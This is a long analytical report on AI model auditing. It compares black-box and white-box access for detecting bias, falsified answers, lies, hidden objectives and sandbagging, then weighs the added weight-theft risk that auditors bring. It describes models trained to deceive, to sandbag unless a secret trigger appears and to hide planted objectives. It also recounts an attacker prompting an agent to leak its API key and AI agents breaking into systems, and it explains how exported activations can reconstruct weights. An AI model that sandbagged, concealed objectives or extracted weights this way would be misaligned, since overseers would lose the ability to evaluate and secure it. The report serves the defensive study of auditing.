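| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Is the answer that the developer passed on the one the model gave? | Did the model lie in this reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
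| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

White-box access helped least with measuring unequal treatment, cutting the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where 0.01 is one percentage point of difference between the groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor network was reasonably large, and a larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can already see outputs mainly needs more of them.

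Suppose hiring software accepts about half the applicants from each of two groups, and an auditor compares the acceptance rates in n applications, half from each group. The standard error of her estimate is about 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 applications and 0.01 for 10,000. If she sends only 100, she can learn little about the other 9,900 from the model's activations. This fits Cen and Alur's case for black-box audits, though Cen is an author of both papers.

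Access mattered most for detecting falsified answers. Suppose an auditor sends a bank's model a loan application that it would reject, and the bank returns the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it would approve. The researchers made these swaps hard to spot by choosing the closest input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only the prediction did no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.50), however much data or computing power she had, because "approve" looks the same whichever application produced it.

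Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried details of the application that later layers had lost. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

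An auditor who fears this kind of fraud may be better protected by a secure enclave than by activations. If the model runs in an enclave that takes her encrypted inputs directly and signs its outputs, the developer can't swap the input. Without an enclave, she gets the activations from the developer she distrusts. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers of activations to be harder for a developer than flipping one answer, but their simulated developer sent genuine activations from the wrong input and didn't try to disguise them.

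Both tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, trained on synthetic data. The results are good evidence about which resource matters for which kind of question, but not about what numbers to expect from an audit of a language model.

### Familiar lies and new ones

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used real language models and a public collection of their lies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The auditor network saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its AUROC, averaged over the models, was:

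| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts alone, and the best result required both transcripts and hidden layers. Nearly all of the gain came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor trying to detect lies like these could therefore ask for the activations of just one layer and lose very little. But a contract promising "one hidden layer" would have to specify which one, since the layer nearest the input also helped to detect falsified answers.

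The value of access also varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Gemma. More transcripts could also make up for missing layers with Mistral's model, though they couldn't on average across models. A regulator who set an access rule after testing one model might require too much or too little access to the next.

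These lies were also unusually easy to check because they concerned simple facts. An auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught most of them without seeing any activations. A lie detector is more useful when nobody can look up the truth, such as when a model describes its own intentions.

The researchers therefore tried the same detectors on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. In one kind, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. In another, under similar pressure, the model gives a different answer from its usual one. In a third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones.

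That drop is larger in practice than it may look. Suppose the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets her threshold to wrongly flag 1% of honest replies. She would catch about 83% of lies with an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 4% with an AUROC of 0.67.

The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47) on lies in which the model picked a different answer under pressure, most likely because they had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. On Llama, their performance fell least on the false self-descriptions, where the model may also have been told to lie.

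Training on more data sometimes made detectors worse at catching new lies. On average, detectors that used hidden layers performed about equally well on new lies with up to about 560 training transcripts, then declined, while their scores on familiar lies kept rising. An auditor who tested only on familiar lies would think her detector was still improving. More access could also hurt. When the model picked a different answer under pressure, detectors did best with word probabilities alone and slightly worse when hidden layers were added.

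The strongest result in favour of using activations applies when the auditor already has examples of the kind of lie she is looking for. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which white-box deception detectors beat black-box ones only weakly.

Their experiments leave out much of what Casper and colleagues mean by white-box access. The simulated auditor could read activations but couldn't change them, compute gradients, fine-tune the model or inspect its training data. It also couldn't use one answer to choose its next query. A better method might find more with the same access. But many of the published charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which is a better result than an auditor with one attempt should expect.

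### A hidden objective, with weights and training data together

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors in a game. The researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process in ways its designers wouldn't want, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to sending queries failed.

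This is the best-known experimental result in favour of deep access, but it is a small one. If the four teams were equally able and exactly one failed by bad luck, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful teams had both. This matters because an auditor can search training data without access to the weights. The data in this game may also have been unusually revealing. Sheshadri and colleagues present a training method, inspired by the game, that uses documents describing the behaviour the researchers want to plant. An auditor who can search such documents might find a description of the fault. In a real company, a harmful objective would more likely arise by accident, from thousands of training tasks that each look harmless.

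Later work suggests that activations can sometimes be enough for auditors who lack the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a tool that translates activations into English and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed without the model's training data. To measure how much training data helps on its own, researchers would need to give some auditors the data and only query access to the model, and repeat the auditing game often enough to rule out luck.

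### Models that hide what they can do

If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could catch this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a secret trigger. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

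The red team made its models hard to judge. It trained one sandbagger, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model, including the probabilities the smaller model gave each word. Cedar's mistakes therefore looked like those of a genuinely weak model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one and answered 8. With the trigger, it gave the right answer, 11. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. The red team also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as a fondness for double negatives, to attract false suspicion.

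In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 and could fine-tune the models. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each honest model. Its estimates were:

| Model | What it really was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
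|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to improve its chances of winning, but it had still misjudged most of the models.

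Much of the team's error came from prompting. The team expected a good prompt to improve a sandbagger's performance more than an honest model's, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts. The probes did better. They correctly gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. This mistrust was reasonable, since double negatives also triggered the probes. The rules also helped the probes by preventing the red team from training its models directly against white-box detectors, which a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor might do.

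Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one example of a stronger model solving a test problem, which was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that kind of task. This exposed Cedar and would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it on Oak. With time to fine-tune Oak and Yew properly, the team would probably have got four of the five right.

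The fifth, Baobab, shows why this method removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. One example also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, even though Baobab had not been sandbagging. An auditor who sees such an improvement can't tell whether the model was hiding an ability or just needed help to use it.

For many audits, that distinction doesn't matter. An auditor checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon can fine-tune it, test it again and report the higher score. But if she is checking whether the model tries to deceive its evaluators, she needs to know why the original score was low. Fine-tuning also has to match the task. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, although training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a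 correct example to train on.

The game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round, so its results don't give a reliable success rate. The red team also trained sandbagging directly into the models, which may have made it easier to remove than sandbagging that a model developed on its own.

### Where black-box tools did better

Human auditing games are slow, and a team can't replay one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent that could investigate many models many times. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

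The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With 16 runs for every model and tool, the average success rates included:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
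| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, so it may reveal something it has learned not to say in conversation. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation works in a similar way. For example, models that praised only Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent where to look. The agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, and no white-box tool helped. Both techniques had already appeared in the hidden-objective game.

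These tools don't need activations, but they need more than a customer's chat window, which always labels the user's words as the user's and the reply as the assistant's. An auditor would have to ask the developer for a more flexible interface. This is a much smaller request than access to the weights, but a definition of black-box access that covered only the public product would exclude it.

The helper model mattered as much as the access. It wrote many varied inputs for the agent and returned all the results. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion but no helper, the agent never used text completion.

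White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out across the four groups tested. The researchers planted each behaviour using documents that described it for some models and sample conversations for others. They trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. On models trained with documents and the weaker method, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With conversations and the weaker method, they changed it by less than a point. In the two groups trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

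White-box tools could still help a lot in individual cases. In one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features) and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). With two of the black-box tools, it found the bias in 15.

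The agent also failed to use good evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also followed false leads when steering for honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap between having evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models, so a newer agent might get more out of the white-box tools, though it might also get more out of the black-box ones.

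No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which combined training on sample conversations with the stronger training against confession. Auditors don't know whether a real frontier model would resemble these or the easy ones. All the behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

### Which questions need which access

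The experiments support different requests for different audits:

| Audit question | Most useful access in these experiments |
|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs for a large number of queries |
| Did the developer report the real answers? | Activations from early and late layers |
| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | One layer near the output, with labelled examples |
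| Is it telling a new kind of lie? | Nothing reliable |
| How well could the model perform a dangerous task? | Fine-tuning on a correct example of that task |
| Is it deliberately hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning and probes, with frequent false alarms |
| Does it have a bad habit that nobody has described? | Control over how the model produces text, and sometimes activations or training data |

None of these requests requires the developer to give the auditor a copy of the weights. The blue team in the sandbagging game did receive the weights, but a developer could run the same fine-tuning on its own servers.

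The evidence is thinner for two of Casper and colleagues' main arguments. None of these experiments measured how many more failures an auditor finds in a closed language model by using its gradients. The experiments tested whether auditors could find a planted fault, but Casper and colleagues hoped interpretability would also help auditors show that a fault was absent. If an auditor misses half of the planted faults, her finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no faults.

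Some evidence comes from real models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests but misbehaved about 8% of the time after researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being evaluated. Testing outputs alone had been falsely reassuring, although nobody knows whether 8% is the true rate.

### How far auditors can trust what they read

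The newest tools for reading activations produce plain English, which makes them easy to use and believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents one such tool, a natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation h into a written explanation, and a second model reads the explanation and uses it to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. This requires no human labels, and every explanation comes with a score for how closely ĥ matches h.

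The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E averages over many inputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the versions built for three Claude models. It points out that the score compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the explanation is true.

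The two models could develop a private code. Suppose the first writes "the user is fond of gardening" whenever the activation indicates a conservative user, and the second learns to rebuild the right activation from that phrase. The score would be excellent, but an auditor looking for political pandering would see only a claim about gardening. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such codes developed consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The share of claims that the second model relied on to rebuild the activation was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. This doesn't show that the tools for Claude have the same fault, but a high score can't rule it out.

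Even an honest explanation of an activation may misidentify what it represents. The tool might report that a model believes it is being tested when the activation represents only that the prompt looks artificial. Steering the activation could change the model's behaviour in either case, so an auditor would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

Better training doesn't remove all of these problems. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tools on auditing tasks such as noticing that a misleading hint had influenced a model, or that a model had made something up without saying so. They reduced false claims and improved the results, partly by using activations from several layers. Every score rose early in training, but long training made some auditing results worse. As with the lie detectors, a tool can become less useful to auditors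 even as it improves on its training objective.

An auditor can guard against some of these errors by testing a tool on planted faults first and checking its findings by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cross-checked their tool's findings when they used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Such checks take time, and if a developer supplied only the tool's written explanations, the auditor couldn't check them against the activations or try a different tool.

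Reading activations may soon matter more, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. The team also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood.

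The researchers who build these tools have also lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind described their team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on narrower, practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and use ways of monitoring activations because written reasoning may reveal less in future.

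## How much theft risk an auditor adds

Employees and cloud companies already handle a model's weights, and a thief can bribe, deceive or hack any of them. Excluding auditors would remove only the risk they add. Nobody has measured that risk, but security researchers have listed the routes to the weights in detail, so it is possible to separate the routes an auditor opens from those that exist anyway.

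### Routes that an auditor opens

RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories, is still the standard one. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Most of the victims were governments and ordinary companies, so the list shows how attackers get in but not how often they would succeed against an AI developer. The last column of the table below applies the list to auditors.

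| Category | Routes | What an auditor may add |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Her own analysis tools, if they run near the weights |
| Stealing or misusing credentials | 4 | Another login |
| Breaking the access-control system itself | 4 | Nothing |
| Going around the security system | 3 | An extra copy of the weights, or a special way in |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A more revealing interface than customers get |
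| Wiretaps, side channels and reaching isolated networks | 3 | A second place to listen, if she works off-site |
| Physical access | 7 | Her laptop, home, hotel room and office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Her employer, as a supplier with inside information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Another person to bribe, threaten or recruit |

Some of these additions have led to serious breaches elsewhere. RAND's examples include the US Office of Personnel Management, where hackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential to reach tens of millions of security-clearance records. Hackers breached Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors. The attack on the password manager LastPass began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

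The number of new routes an auditor gives thieves to the weights depends on how she works. If she only sends prompts, she adds an account. If she works on the developer's computers in the developer's building, she adds a person and a login. If she takes a copy of the weights away, she also adds her devices and a second site that the developer doesn't guard, so the weights could be stolen from her office even if the developer's own servers were perfectly secure.

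An auditor may also learn how the developer protects its systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that giving outsiders even high-level information about a company's security architecture creates a risk. If she finds a gap in the monitoring, she has to record it, and her notes would be useful to a thief until the developer closes the gap.

The two known leaks that RAND counted are a good reason not to hand out copies. In both, the weights leaked through outsiders who had received them legitimately. One leak began after Meta sent its model to researchers who had applied for it, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the other on an employee of an early customer. Neither case was an audit, and both companies had shared the models fairly freely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, presumably because it doesn't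 count such leaks as thefts.

Attackers have many other ways to steal a model, whether or not its developer admits auditors. Hackers can exploit flaws in the developer's software, and spies can apply for jobs there. RAND's list also includes distillation, which requires only an ordinary account.

### How exposed the weights already are

A developer's engineers need the weights to train, test and run its models, and cloud companies own many of the servers. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI distinguished its technology partner, Microsoft, from third parties, who use its most capable models through an interface so that the weights stay under control. A developer with such a partner already depends on another large company's staff and security.

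RAND grades a developer's security by the attackers it could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Level 2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024.

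Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. If the report is right, a capable state might be able to steal the weights without involving an auditor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab with a similar weakness. The lab limits outgoing data from employees' devices and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, but doesn't design its security to stop states or sophisticated insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers have made no public commitments on security, so some may be even less secure.

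AI agents add to the risk from inside a company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

Attackers have improved since RAND made its list. Its experts scored how feasible each route was for five kinds of attacker, and judged eight routes realistic only for states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns that AI will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. The later success of OpenAI's models against AISI's simulated network supports this warning, so the scores are now more out of date than the list of routes. Easier hacking makes developers less safe, but it may be worse for small auditing organisations, which capable attackers might once have ignored.

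Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work to trade secrets and identified 44 routes to stealing them. Their participants thought that attackers of every level, even amateurs, could readily exploit people.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the strongest protection of weights, designed against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in isolated, guarded sections of a network. Fine-tuning and interpretability work would take place inside these sections, using only code that had passed testing and been digitally signed. Only people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter the secure areas without an escort. An auditor could still do white-box work under these rules but would have to wait for approval of each new program.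 The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

### Whether auditors are riskier than staff

Casper and colleagues argue that controlled interfaces, secure rooms and legal penalties like those for financial auditors could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level that developers and regulators already accept from employees. As a precedent for on-site auditing, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

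Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pass on more trade secrets than auditors would. This is plausible, since developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

How much an auditor adds to the risk of weight theft depends on where she works. If she uses the developer's computers, through an account with no more access than an employee's, she isn't obviously an easier target for hackers than an employee. She may also need access for only a few months. She never needs permission to copy the whole weights file, which RAND's level 3 restricts to 20 people. Popular software for interpretability research gives its user full access to the weights, which may be dangerous, but the developer's own researchers may use the same software.

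Other differences make an outside auditor riskier than an employee. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of stealing data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Colleagues who have known an auditor for a month are less likely to notice that she has changed. She also has no career or shares at the developer to lose. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers could give outsiders equally strong reasons to follow the rules without supporting legal structures. If she audits several companies, she is also worth more to a spy than an employee of one.

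A developer can remove some of these differences by choosing its auditors carefully. At level 3, RAND expects any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself. It also says no third-party service should have access to the weights. An auditor working on site, using the developer's systems, could plausibly fit within these rules, but an auditing firm with a copy of the weights on its own servers couldn't.

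### METR's security record

The auditor METR, which works with unreleased models and confidential information from several developers, published an unusually detailed account of its security in February 2026. It described six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its replies. Staff log in with physical security keys, mostly from approved devices, and their work computers run only approved programs. New employees rehearse answers to awkward questions, because even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal information.

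METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and has its security tested at least once a year. It obtained a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside assessor examines the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time. The assessor doesn't test whether people keep to those controls over the following months.

In March, an attacker found a way around them. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal server, with a public web page that required a Google login. The page's AI-written code had a flaw that silently disabled the login for several days. According to METR (2026), the attacker probably found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for terms related to language models. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key, a code that lets a program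 use a company's models at the account holder's expense.

That key worked only for publicly available models, but the attacker used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. Only some users of its dashboard could see the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding usage limits. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. When METR traced the problem, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped the laptop and told the developer.

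In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other sites and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

Around the same time, METR's public site for reading test transcripts had a flaw that could have let outsiders query unpublished data. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly included some data from sensitive ones. METR took the faulty part of the site offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher eventually reported it and received a reward. The attackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that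 they had discovered the flaw or obtained anything private.

METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident and calls both near misses. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the March findings and made its own assessment. There is little other evidence, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* relies on METR's account. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public sites from its internal systems, added spending alerts where possible and tightened the rules on using its credentials on personal machines.

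Neither incident shows how well METR would protect model weights, because METR doesn't list weights among the data it handles. Its most sensitive category covers information about model architectures, training processes, release dates and developers' internal incidents. The next most sensitive covers access to unreleased models and models without safeguards. A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights the way it can cancel a stolen API key.

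The incidents show that ordinary mistakes can expose data despite careful rules. If the server in March had held a model of 1.5 terabytes, the attacker could have copied it all in three weeks at about 7 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. METR's rules would presumably have kept weights off a personal server, but sensitive data still ended up in the wrong database despite those rules. Larger organisations make similar mistakes. RAND cites a case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. METR's record is therefore only weak evidence that auditors are more careless than developers' staff, but it does give developers a good reason to keep the weights on their own servers during an audit.

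### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access carries an independent 0.1% chance per year of being the route through which someone steals the weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then:

| People who already have access | Without auditors | With 6 auditors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points |

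The auditors increase the total risk by less than 3% of its previous value at the first company, but by about 30% at the second. The proportional increase is larger where security is tight, so a developer that has worked hard to restrict access has more reason to question each new person. However, the expected damage depends on the increase in percentage points, which is almost the same at both companies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

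The added risk also depends on how long auditors have access. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI. If the risk ends when their access ends, six people would add only about 0.2 points at either company in this example.

The 0.1% figure may well be too high. If five developers each had a yearly risk of 18.1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them suffered a theft in three years. Yet no theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. Either the risk per person is lower, developers give fewer people access, or some thefts have gone undetected or unreported. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states.

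The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because attackers can choose their targets. If a spy agency approaches only the person who seems easiest to compromise, six auditors who are as careful as the staff may add almost no risk, but one careless auditor could add more than all the others together.

### Weighing detection against theft

A developer or regulator can compare the two sides of the decision directly. Deeper access is worth giving if

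ΔD × H > ΔT × L,

where ΔD is the increase in the chance that the audit finds a serious fault, H is the harm that finding it would avert, ΔT is the increase in the chance of theft, and L is the loss if a theft happens.

Suppose an audit raises the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points, and a theft would cost $10 billion. The added expected loss is $20 million. If a fault would cause $1 billion of harm, the audit breaks even when deeper access raises the chance of finding the fault by 2 percentage points, provided the developer always fixes what the auditor finds. If the developer acts on one finding in seven, deeper access has to raise that chance by 14 points. One in seven is roughly the share of significant findings that drew a specific public response in the Belfer Center's study.

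An auditor's access should be compared with the next-safest way to do the same work. Suppose an auditor can run her whole analysis in the developer's building, but would prefer to take a copy of the weights to her own office. The copy adds to ΔD only what she can do more quickly or privately there, but it raises ΔT by adding another site where the weights could be stolen. The copy would rarely pass the test, even if the audit itself easily did.

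Nobody has measured all four terms for a real audit. Experiments have estimated ΔD for faults that researchers planted, but not for the faults that frontier models actually have. H depends on what would have happened if nobody had found the fault. L depends on who steals the model, what they do with it and how soon its abilities become available elsewhere.

The added theft risk, ΔT, is especially hard to estimate from experience, because thefts are rare and auditors are few. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor's yearly risk is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 person-years of access without a theft. With six auditors working full-time at each of five developers, that would take 100 years.

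Developers could learn more quickly by testing their defences. At level 3, RAND recommends that an elite outside team attack the company's systems using an employee's credentials. The developer could also give that team an auditor's login and laptop, and compare how close each attempt came to the weights. This would test Casper and colleagues' claim that auditors need not be riskier than staff, though it wouldn't give a yearly probability of theft. It would reveal less about bribery and blackmail, which are harder to simulate, although RAND's level 4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity.

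## Whether remote and sealed access can still leak the weights

An auditor who works through an interface or in a secure room receives results but never the weights file. If the results contain enough information about the weights, she could use them to rebuild part of the model, and so could anyone who hacked her laptop. Casper and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and basic linear algebra shows how easily it could happen.

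### Rebuilding a layer from its activations

Much of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a large matrix of weights, W, to get y = Wx. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, some of these matrices turn 8,192 numbers into 28,672, so each holds about 235 million weights.

An auditor who exports x and y for a single token has 28,672 equations, one for each output, but each equation contains 8,192 unknown weights. With 8,192 tokens, she has as many equations as unknowns. She can place the inputs side by side in a square matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, so that Y = WX. If no input is a linear combination of the others, X has an inverse, and W = YX⁻¹.

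At two bytes per number, the inputs take up 134 MB and the outputs 470 MB. The auditor has exported 604 MB of activations and can work out all 470 MB of the weights. Rounding would make the answer slightly inexact, and some inputs would be nearly alike, so she might need extra tokens, but neither would protect the layer for long.

An honest auditor could collect this much by accident. Each token provides one input and one output, so 41 replies of 200 tokens would be enough, and interpretability research often needs far more. Averaging the activations over each reply doesn't prevent the leak, because the average output is still W times the average input. Gradients can leak weights too, because they are computed by working backwards through the same matrix. Gradients from both sides of a layer therefore give equations of the same kind.

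The simplest protection is to export activations from only one side of a layer. Without matching inputs and outputs, the auditor can't set up these equations. This would have little effect on lie detection, where one layer provides most of the benefit, but it would hamper a researcher tracing a computation from layer to layer. Casper and colleagues doubted that a fixed rule about what to share would work in every case. They suggested letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone rule on the objection.

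### A final layer recovered through a public interface

Seeing only a layer's outputs can still reveal information about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models through the interface that customers used. OpenAI had given permission, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

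A model's final layer turns h internal numbers, where h is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens. The lists of scores can therefore differ in only h independent directions, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects more than h lists can find the width by counting these directions. The same calculation gives the layer's weights, W, in a scrambled form, WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker can't undo the scrambling because they never see the layer's inputs.

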